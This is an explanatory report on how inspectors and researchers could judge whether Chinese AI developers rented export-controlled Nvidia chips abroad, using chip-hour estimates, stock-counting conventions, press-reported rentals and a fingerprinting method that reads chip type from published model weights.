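# Rented overseas cloud compute as an explanation for chip-stock mismatches

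## Chip stocks, training runs and the gaps between them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Many leading developers, including Chinese ones, train on accelerators designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts which of these Nvidia may sell to China, so governments and researchers want to know how many chips China has and of what type. Finished models offer some evidence, because a model gives some indication of how much computation its training took. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which make up the model), these may also hold traces of the chip type. Sometimes this evidence does not match what the developer or its country has declared.

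One explanation is that the developer rented the chips abroad. A customer in Shenzhen can use an accelerator in a Malaysian data center as easily as a customer in Kuala Lumpur can, because either one only has to send data and instructions over a network and retrieve the trained model. Another explanation is that the chips may be in the developer's own country but unreported. The Straits Times mentioned both smuggling into China and computing facilities abroad in a November 2026 article about Chinese developers' use of advanced Nvidia chips. To judge between these explanations, the verifier (used from here on for an inspectorate, an export-control agency or an outside researcher) first needs to know exactly what is missing.

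### From a training run to chip-hours

During training, a model makes a prediction about a piece of its data, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over trillions of words. Training a large model can take more than 10²⁴ multiplications and additions. That is far too many for one chip, so developers split the work among thousands of accelerators joined by fast links. The chips spend part of their time waiting for one another's results, so they reach only a fraction of their peak speed. Engineers call that fraction utilisation.

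The usual unit for the whole effort is the chip-hour, one accelerator in use for one hour:

chip-hours required = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

A hypothetical training run requires 5 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H200 reaches on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the run needs about 3.5 million chip-hours, which is close to 400 years on one chip or 58 days on 2,500 chips.

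A run of that size is modest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI development as using thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and says frontier work was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

### Two kinds of mismatch

A mismatch in quantity is the number of chip-hours a run required minus the number the declared chip stock could have supplied. The supply is the number of declared chips, times the hours in the training period, times the share of the chips that were free for the job. Suppose the developer of the invented model has declared 1,000 chips of the same type, and all of them were used for the run for the full 58 days. They would have supplied about 1.4 million chip-hours. That leaves about 2.1 million missing, equivalent to another 1,500 chips running for the same period.

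That figure depends heavily on the length of the training period. If training took 21 weeks instead of eight, the 1,000 declared chips could have done all of it, and there would be no mismatch. If half of those chips were answering users' questions the whole time, the mismatch would be larger. When the stock contains several chip types, the verifier also has to convert them to a common unit, since an older chip does less training per hour.

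A mismatch in type is simpler. The model shows signs of having been trained on a chip that the country is not supposed to have, which neither a longer training period nor a larger stock of permitted chips can explain. Even a few thousand of these chips can be conspicuous in a country that owns a million others.

### What there is to compare with

Both definitions assume that a country has declared its chip stock, but most countries have not. No agreement in force appears to oblige states to declare their accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed plans for controlling AI hardware internationally and treated all of them as proposals. Two 2025 papers describe registers that do not yet exist. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give each party 120 days from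 entry into force to hand over a register of its chip clusters above a set size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which owners would record their chips and the chips' locations, and update the record at every sale.

In practice, the verifier works out a chip stock from company statements, export licences and outside estimates. The most comprehensive estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use comes from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies. It attributed 1.12 million to China without breaking them down by company, and 3.36 million to other owners, some small firms and some unknown.

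China's stock, equivalent to 1.12 million of the chips in the example, could in theory supply the example's 3.5 million chip-hours in a little over three hours. Nobody could organise a run that way, and most of those chips have other work, but a single model of this size will still hardly ever produce a mismatch in quantity for China as a whole. It can produce one for a single company if there is a reliable figure for that company's chips. Even then, the company may have rented from a larger Chinese firm's cloud at home, in which case chips already counted in the national stock would explain the shortfall. For China, a mismatch in chip type is likely to be more informative than one in quantity.

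### Rival explanations

Five explanations compete whenever a gap appears, and only two of them involve chips outside the country.

- The estimate is wrong. In the example, utilisation of 30% instead of 40% raises the requirement from 3.5 to 4.6 million chip-hours, and a developer with exactly enough chips suddenly seems to be hiding some. Errors in the estimated size of the model or its training data carry through in the same way. A chip identification can be mistaken too.
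- The count omits chips that arrived or were made lawfully. Licensed imports may be newer than the last stock figure, and home-made accelerators, such as those of the Chinese company Huawei, may never have entered it. Huawei chips can fill a gap in chip-hours, but they cannot explain the trace of an Nvidia chip.
- The developer used an overseas rental: accelerators that stand in another country and belong to someone else.
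- The developer owns chips abroad, usually through a subsidiary. Data-center executives and other industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms get at Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia either by buying computing power or by installing their own server cabinets. Over the network the two arrangements look much the same.
- There is undeclared domestic hardware. The chips may be smuggled, or they may have come in legally before the controls and gone unreported since.

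Baker and colleagues separate two ways in which computing can escape inspectors. Known data centers can do work that nobody accounts for, and there can be data centers that nobody knows about. Overseas rental will usually be the first kind. Somebody built the site, connected it to the grid and bought its chips, so the verifier has a place to visit and an operator (the company that runs the data center) to question. With undeclared domestic hardware, the verifier may have neither. Baker and colleagues also warn that small evasions of both kinds can add up. A mismatch can likewise have more than one cause. If a developer rented 1,000 chips in Malaysia and had another 1,500 undeclared at home, its rental contract would be genuine but would leave most of the gap unexplained.

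### Place, owner and user

Whether a rental produces a mismatch depends on how analysts count the chip stock. They can assign a chip to the country where it is located, its owner's country, or its user's country.

Suppose a Malaysian operator owns 2,500 accelerators in Johor, the Malaysian state opposite Singapore, and a developer in Shenzhen uses all of them for a training run. They add nothing to China's chip stock if chips are counted by location or owner, but they add 2,500 if chips are counted by user.

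| Arrangement | China's stock by place | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Johor, owned by a Malaysian operator, rented from Shenzhen | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| In Johor, owned and used by a Shenzhen developer's subsidiary | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| In Shenzhen, owned and used by the developer, never declared | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The last row gives the true count, but the declared count would be zero in every column, so undeclared domestic hardware produces a mismatch under any convention. A rental produces no mismatch if the declaration counts chips by user.

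Counting by owner requires a decision about subsidiaries. The middle row shows 2,500 only if the Malaysian company's chips are attributed to its parent in Shenzhen. Counting by user is difficult too, because the tenant (the customer the operator assigns the chips to) may be a reseller, with the real user one or two contracts further on. A count by user also goes out of date quickly. The Shenzhen developer needs the Johor chips for 58 days, or about 16% of a year, and a bank in Bangkok may be using the same machines the next month. Strictly speaking, a count by user should therefore be in chip-hours.

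Even a count by location depends on whether Hong Kong is treated as part of China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage there, all waiting for Chinese regulators to allow them into the mainland. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, but for Chinese import purposes the chips have not yet arrived. The choice of boundary changes China's counted stock by more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole country. It doesn't change the chip-hours available, because the stored chips aren't running.

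When two countries use different reporting conventions, their declarations can count the same chips twice or omit them entirely. If Malaysia reports chips by location and China reports them by user, the 2,500 rented chips in Johor appear in both declarations, and anyone who adds the two gets 5,000. If Malaysia reports only chips that Malaysian companies own, and China reports only chips on Chinese soil, the subsidiary's 2,500 chips appear in neither declaration. Serial numbers would expose the double count if both countries listed them, but they wouldn't help find chips that neither country lists. A registry like the proposed one would establish the chips' owners and locations, but the verifier would still need some record of their users to detect rentals.

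US export controls now depend on where a chip is shipped, who owns it and who uses it. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the fund manager Stephen Wu said in The Straits Times's report, giving the example of chips in Johor and a customer in Shenzhen. His summary omits the owner. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that advanced chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a licence wherever the company takes delivery, and it dated that requirement to November 2023. Days after Wu's remark, a US rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing power to such companies. Until then, a Chinese developer had a reason to rent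 chips abroad instead of buying them there, and also to describe a purchase as a rental.

### Which chips China may buy

Identifying a mismatch in chip type requires knowing which chips a country may have, and for China that changed during 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, opened the way for exports of the H200, a chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation. US officials now decide license applications for China case by case if the chip is below limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The TPP limit is 21,000, and the H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, based on a thousand trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Among other conditions, an independent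 laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received.

All more powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, still need a licence that officials presume they will refuse, which in practice amounts to a ban. The January rule also affects counts of chips by location, because a company in Shenzhen can get a case-by-case review if it applies for H200s at home, while an application to send the same chips to its subsidiary in Johor faces the presumption of refusal.

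Permission to sell brought few chips into China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the first sizeable deliveries reached the mainland only in the summer of 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Each buyer was licensed for up to 100,000 chips, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips kept off the mainland. Reuters reported in November that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and said there were no plans to resume.

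The date of a training run therefore matters as much as the type of chip. Tencent's use of H200s on the mainland in October 2026 is consistent with licensed imports. Its use of the same chips in March would have been hard to explain by licensed imports, since a US trade official told Congress as late as mid-July that only a very small quantity had shipped. Signs that a Chinese model was trained on Blackwell chips raise the question of how its developer got access to them, whatever the date.

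## Reported cases of Chinese developers renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that wanted Blackwell chips in 2025 could not expect a licence to import them, but it could rent them in a nearby country. Since June 2025, journalists have described several such rentals, a few with chip counts and prices. These cases give a verifier some idea of how likely rental is before examining any particular model. Most articles repeat a handful of original reports, especially from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, so there are fewer cases than the amount of coverage might lead a reader to think.

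### Six reports

The most detailed account of a single rental is *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal article by Huang and Lin (2025). They reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese company, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. Servers of this kind usually hold eight accelerators, so the company probably rented about 2,400, close to the 2,500 in the hypothetical run above.

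According to the report on Slashdot, the engineers spread the drives over four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. They later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. At two bytes per parameter, 300 gigabytes would be enough for a model of 150 billion parameters. A one-gigabit line could have carried the training data to Malaysia in about a week, but because the engineers carried it on drives, a verifier watching for large data transfers out of China would have missed this run. Malaysia's government said it was looking into the matter (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025).

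In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, citing two people with direct knowledge. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. The sources said offshore training had increased since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The article doesn't give the type or number of chips or name the data centers' operators. It describes DeepSeek as an exception because it trained in China on Nvidia chips it had collected before the US bans.

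The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia through the telecoms company Indosat. Tan (2026) cites this case in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, and judges the cluster big enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too small to train new ones. That is probably right for the largest models, but many important models are smaller. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts one B200, a common Blackwell chip, as about 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s, which would make INF Tech's cluster equal to roughly 5,750 H100s. DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on chips with about the H100's arithmetic power. If INF Tech used its chips as efficiently, it could repeat that run in about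 20 days.

Tencent made a larger deal in December 2025. Tan puts it at $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider.

The largest reported figure is for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes the hardware as 500 rack-sized systems of 72 chips each. The deployment was still a plan at the time. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* says the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan went through, and that an Aolani spokesman told the Journal the company was then operating with about $100 million of hardware. At the planned price per chip, $100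 million would buy about 1,400 chips, or 4% of the planned total.

ByteDance had already been renting servers with H100s in Malaysia from Aolani, on a smaller scale, since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). A verifier examining a ByteDance model from early 2026 could therefore consider a Malaysian rental plausible, but would have no grounds for assuming it included 36,000 Blackwells.

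The last of the six reports is a November 2026 Reuters story, which AsiaOne ran as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese companies feared a US crackdown on remote access and wanted to reserve foreign capacity first. They mostly described preparation. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, some companies had contacted data-center operators, and smaller AI labs were thinking about it. Reuters mentioned no signed contract.

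| Developer | Operator and place | Chips | Reported | State of the deal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company | Unnamed, Malaysia | About 300 Nvidia servers | June 2025 | In use | Registry document for the local company; otherwise press account |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Unnamed, Southeast Asia | Not given | November 2025 | In use | Two unnamed people |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | November 2025 | In use | Press report cited by Tan |
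| Tencent | Unnamed, Japan | 15,000 B200s | Deal of December 2025 | Agreed | Tan's account |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | March 2026 | Planned | Unnamed people; Aolani spokesman on existing hardware |
| Several, unnamed | Unnamed, mainly Southeast Asia | Not given | November 2026 | Enquiries | Three unnamed people |

The INF Tech case is the only one with a named developer, a specified chip generation and number of chips, and chips already in use. No one has publicly linked that cluster to a particular released model.

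### Who signs with whom

A rental can involve as many as five parties. The chip owner buys the servers, usually from a company that assembles them around Nvidia's chips. An operator houses and runs them. A reseller may take a large block of capacity and divide it among customers. The developer's local subsidiary rents a share of that capacity, and engineers in China use it remotely. One company often fills two of these roles, and small deals may skip the reseller. Each party has a contract only with those directly before and after it in the chain, so the owner may never learn the developer's name.

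In the Aolani plan, Aivres, a server builder, supplies the machines, Aolani owns and operates them, and ByteDance uses them. In the hard-drive case, the Chinese company put another company between itself and the operator. It registered an entity in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent, according to the registry document in the Wall Street Journal's report. The companies involved thought a Malaysian customer might attract less scrutiny. A verifier who searched the operator's customer list for a Chinese name would probably have found nothing, and the registry would have led only as far as the offshore parent.

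Singapore business filings reviewed by Reuters show that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The filings do not establish that Alibaba rented chips from either company. If a customer finances the purchase of the servers it rents, it has some of an owner's interest in them, so renting can be hard to distinguish from owning.

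Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) calls ByteDance the main tenant of MY06, a Bridge Data Centres campus. In the data-center trade, a tenant may rent computing power, or it may use colocation, renting only space, electricity and cooling for servers that it or somebody else owns. ByteDance's tenancy therefore places its computing at MY06 but doesn't show who owns the chips, which determines whether they belong in China's stock under a count by owner.

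Nvidia has reportedly begun to limit how much its partners rent to Chinese customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a quota requiring 51% of the partners' business to come from non-Chinese customers. Nvidia would have little need for such a quota unless Chinese customers already used about half or more of some partners' capacity. The quota also gives customers and operators a new reason to put a Malaysian or Singaporean company's name on the contract.

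### Training abroad, serving at home

Several people in the industry told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many AI companies had settled on a compromise of training models abroad and running the finished models in China to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference. Chinese data-center staff call this *wai xun nei tui* (外训内推), or "training abroad, inference at home". Wallstreetcn republished the Caijing article as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (roughly, "The risks for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power are rising").

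The arrangement reflects the different needs of training and serving. Experts told Caijing that China has plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but too little of the high-end kind needed to train the largest models. Serving can be split into small jobs, and the Financial Times found that Chinese companies were increasingly running it on Chinese-made chips. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, described the same process to Asia Times, in which a company exports its data, trains the model abroad and imports the result. He is one of the few people to describe it under their own name. He also sits on the board of DayOne, which runs data centers in Johor and elsewhere in the region, so he knows the business well and has a stake in it.

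If a developer works this way, a verifier should expect to find Nvidia traces in the weights and mostly Huawei or other Chinese chips in the developer's domestic data centers. Undeclared domestic hardware would leave the same traces in the weights, but it would also require a cluster in China large enough for the training run.

Chinese developers rarely do all their training abroad and all their serving at home. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese rules keep private data in the country, so adapting a model to a Chinese client's own records has to happen in China. A developer can therefore start training a model on rented Blackwells in Malaysia and finish on other chips in Hangzhou. Developers also use foreign clusters for a good deal of serving. Alibaba and ByteDance use Southeast Asian data centers for their customers outside China, and The Decoder, an AI news site, counts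 more than a dozen ByteDance AI apps. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reportedly wanted European data centers mainly for serving but also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Proof that a developer rents chips abroad therefore does not prove that it trained a given model on them.

In its supply estimate, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large-scale training at all, because of latency, the delay on a long-distance connection. This objection looks weak, because the traffic that has to be fast runs between the chips during training, and the chips are in the same building. Traffic between the developer and the site doesn't need to be fast, and the engineers with the hard drives carried most of that data by plane. Latency would become a serious problem if a developer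 split one training run between Johor and Shanghai.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes more practical obstacles to renting Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Renters may get only small allocations, may have to queue, and have limited freedom to adapt the system to their software. A developer with a long lease on a dedicated cluster avoids many of these problems. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years.

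Leases of that length also make a verifier's job harder, because a developer could offer one as the explanation for almost any model it released. If Tencent's Japanese deal ran for five years, its 15,000 chips would supply about 657 million chip-hours. The hypothetical run of 3.5 million chip-hours would use about half a percent of that, and less once the B200's higher speed is counted.

### How much capacity there is to rent

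Most of the reported growth has happened in Johor. Contracted data-center capacity there rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures that Caijing published in August 2026. A Blackwell rack of 72 chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the 500 racks planned for ByteDance would need about 60 megawatts before cooling, less than 3% of Johor's contracted capacity.

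Most of that capacity may not be for AI or for Chinese customers, and some may not exist yet, because operators sign contracts before they finish their buildings. The Financial Times attributed the boom in Singapore and Malaysia to Chinese demand. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* reports that Chinese cloud and platform companies account for 30% of the demand from very large cloud companies in East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, and Western companies for 70%.

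Two researchers have tried to estimate a number of chips from such fragments. Both count in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip to H100s by its peak speed. ChinaTalk's supply estimate puts the computing power that China uses remotely at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a size for each known foreign cluster from a range of possible sizes and adds them up. The largest uncertainty is a Johor cluster involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. The simulation also multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, and no one can check that multiplier against data.

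In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that Chinese customers rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is the sum of reported rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it if the reports are accurate. For the upper bound, King took the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those sold to China, those owned by companies that rent nothing out and those reserved for American AI labs. The cloud providers do not publish the share of their chips that Chinese customers use.

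ChinaTalk's middle estimate and King's lower bound are fairly close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both rely on many of the same news reports. If a newspaper counted a planned cluster as finished, both estimates could include the error.

### Third countries and US clouds

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. In *China's Nvidia Loophole*, Gardizy reported for The Information that big Chinese technology companies had done this or tried to. The main example, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*, was ByteDance, which The Information said was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle. Two unnamed people said China Telecom had looked for a similar arrangement.

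Tan nevertheless finds the evidence for rentals in third countries much stronger. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted US technology through cloud services there, though this doesn't show that they obtained it. Tan says the most likely reason is that Chinese companies know Washington has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence inside US borders, but no Chinese executive confirms this in the sources.

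The Oracle cluster in Johor fits the explanation poorly. As Tan notes, American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers, so an Oracle customer gains limited protection by choosing Malaysia. Price, available power or the chance of a dedicated building may matter as much. Whatever the reason, a verifier checking a claimed rental should look first at Southeast Asia and Japan, but should also consider American data centers.

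### A starting probability

Suppose a large Chinese developer releases a model in mid-2026, and a verifier accepts that it was trained on Blackwell chips. With no other information about the run, how likely is it that the developer rented those chips abroad?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers have remote access to 1.03 million H100-equivalents and that about 452,000 have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher middle estimate for smuggling, 660,000 up to the end of 2025. If developers trained on remote and smuggled chips in proportion to these totals, the chips would be abroad in 69% of cases using ChinaTalk's smuggling figure and 61% using Epoch AI's. These percentages are very uncertain. The lowest estimate for remote access and Epoch AI's highest for smuggling, 1.6 million, give 27%, while the highest estimate for remote access and Epoch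 AI's lowest for smuggling give 86%.

Either the remote pool or the smuggled pool would be large enough to supply all Chinese training. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates that this training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. That is 3% of the remote pool's yearly hours and about 8% of the smuggled pool's. Pool size therefore matters less than whether a developer can assemble enough chips in one place. Rental has an advantage here because an operator delivers a working cluster, while smuggled chips may arrive in small lots and Nvidia will not service them.

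Other considerations lower the figure. ChinaTalk's remote pool includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for themselves, which they own rather than rent, and much of the pool serves users. Counting newspaper stories would also overstate how common rental is compared with smuggling, because rental was legal for most of this period and operators could discuss it with journalists, while smugglers had reason to keep quiet.

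Together, these reports support a starting probability of about 60% for rental, perhaps a third for undeclared hardware at home, and the remainder for chips the developer owns abroad. The 60% is rough, and a single piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the chips were not rented would lower it to 33%.

The figure should also differ between developers. ByteDance has a documented supplier in Malaysia and a campus where it is the main tenant, so 75% or 80% would be reasonable for a ByteDance model. For DeepSeek it should be well under half. The Financial Times's sources said DeepSeek trained in China, and China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a December 2025 report by The Information that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and carried into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and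 called it far-fetched.

A link to Malaysia should, on its own, only slightly raise the probability that rented compute explains a mismatch. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, describes the country both as a transit point for smuggled chips and as a place where Chinese firms invest in computing legally. In August 2026 the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security was compiling separate lists of countries with black markets that move chips into China and countries where Chinese companies rent them, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, but the same country could easily appear on both.

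Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that after the US rule of November 2026, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments. Chinese customers can keep using chips already installed there where their contracts and licences allow it, but fewer new chips will be added. Reuters's sources also said that traders inside China had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips. If both trends last, a model trained on the newest chips in 2027 will be less likely to have used rented chips abroad than one trained in 2026.

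## Identifying the chip type from published model weights

The starting probability above assumed that the verifier already knew a model had used Blackwell chips. US officials and journalists had said that DeepSeek and Moonshot used them, but had not published technical evidence. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small nonprofit group, published such evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. He used only publicly available weights and found signs of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models.

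He looks for a hardware fingerprint, a numerical trace in the weights that shows which class of chip generated their starting values. The trace comes from how PyTorch, the software library most developers use to build and train models, divides work on a GPU.

### How the chip type affects the starting values

Training adjusts a model's weights, so the weights need starting values. PyTorch supplies pseudorandom numbers, which look random but follow entirely from a number called the seed. An engineer who uses the same seed and settings gets the same numbers and can repeat an experiment exactly. On a GPU, PyTorch produces these numbers with a generator called Philox.

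The GPU divides the job among hundreds of thousands of parallel threads. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) compares them to writers filling a long row of boxes, each with a fixed list of numbers to copy from. If there are 48 writers, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. If there are 40, the first fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. The lists are the same in both cases, but most of the numbers end up in different boxes.

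The number of threads depends on the chip. PyTorch's code launches them in blocks of 256 and gives each streaming multiprocessor (SM), one of the processor cores in an Nvidia GPU, as many blocks as it can hold. On Hopper and Blackwell chips an SM holds 2,048 threads, or eight blocks. For a large matrix of weights, this gives:

threads = SMs × 8 × 256 = SMs × 2,048

Suppose the weights in the matrix are numbered from zero and T is the number of threads. The weight at position k comes from thread k mod T (the remainder when k is divided by T). It is that thread's first number if k is below T, its second if k is from T up to 2T, and so on. The weight at position 310,000 has a different origin on each class of chip:

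| Chips | SMs | Threads | Origin of the weight at position 310,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 SXM, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | Thread 39,664, second number |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | Thread 6,896, second number |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | Thread 310,000, first number |

All three layouts put the same numbers in the first 270,336 positions, where every thread is still on its first number. The two Blackwell layouts agree for another 32,768 positions. In a matrix of a billion weights, more than 99.9% of the positions can still be used to tell the chips apart. A matrix with fewer than 270,336 weights cannot be used to tell them apart, because PyTorch launches only as many threads as the matrix needs.

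### Searching for the seed and the layout

Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive almost unchanged. A language model has a row of weights for every word or symbol in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve symbols that never occur in the training data. Training hardly changes the rows for those symbols. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* notes that even weights that did change can retain faint traces of their starting values. A weight's final value is its starting value plus all the adjustments, so over many weights the two remain slightly correlated.

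A slight correlation is enough if there are many weights to compare. A correlation of r over n weights is roughly r√n standard deviations above the level expected from unrelated numbers. A correlation of 0.05 would be invisible on a graph, but over a million weights it is 50 standard deviations above that level.

Since the developers do not publish their seeds or thread counts, DePue had to search for both together. A computer can calculate the starting values each combination would have produced and compare them with the published weights. The right seed with the wrong thread count puts the right numbers in the wrong places, so the correlation largely disappears. Owen explains that the researchers then tested the best combination, unchanged, on weights they had held out of the search, which guards against a combination that fits the first set by luck.

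Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations. PyTorch accepts about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different 64-bit seeds, so even if the search had tried only one layout, it could have covered only one seed in three million. It probably worked because engineers like short, memorable seeds such as 42 or 1234. It would probably have failed if the developer had used a long random seed.

### Eleven models from four developers

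The report's main table covers successive models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Six of the eleven models match Blackwell chips.

| Developer | Model | Released | SMs | Chip class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 132 | Hopper (developer disclosed H800) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
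| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 132 | Hopper (developer disclosed H800) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 132 | Hopper (developer disclosed H800) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
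| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with some extra training at the end. The six Blackwell models may therefore come from only five large training runs.

Each developer in this table moves from Hopper to Blackwell, and none moves back. A method that misread chips at random would probably have put some models out of order. The one mixed case, Kimi K2.7-Code, is not in the table. Moonshot posted it six weeks before K3, and Unemployment Labs found that it consists mostly of Hopper-era weights but has a small part that matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot most likely added a new component to an older model and generated that component's starting values on a newer chip.

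If so, Moonshot had used both 148-SM and 152-SM chips by July 2026. DeepSeek had used both by April, since its two V4 models differ in the same way. Neither company seems to have relied on a single uniform Blackwell cluster, so a rental contract for one site might explain only some of either company's models.

Other Chinese developers had not visibly switched. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips.

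These results fit poorly with the press reports of rentals. Alibaba reportedly trains in Southeast Asia and Tencent has a deal for B200s in Japan, but their models match Hopper. Tencent may be using its B200s to serve users, to train models it has not released, or to continue training models it started elsewhere. DeepSeek, which the Financial Times's sources described as training in China, has two models that match Blackwell. ByteDance has the best-documented rentals, but it has generally kept the weights of its strongest models private, so the method cannot be applied to them.

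### How strong the evidence is

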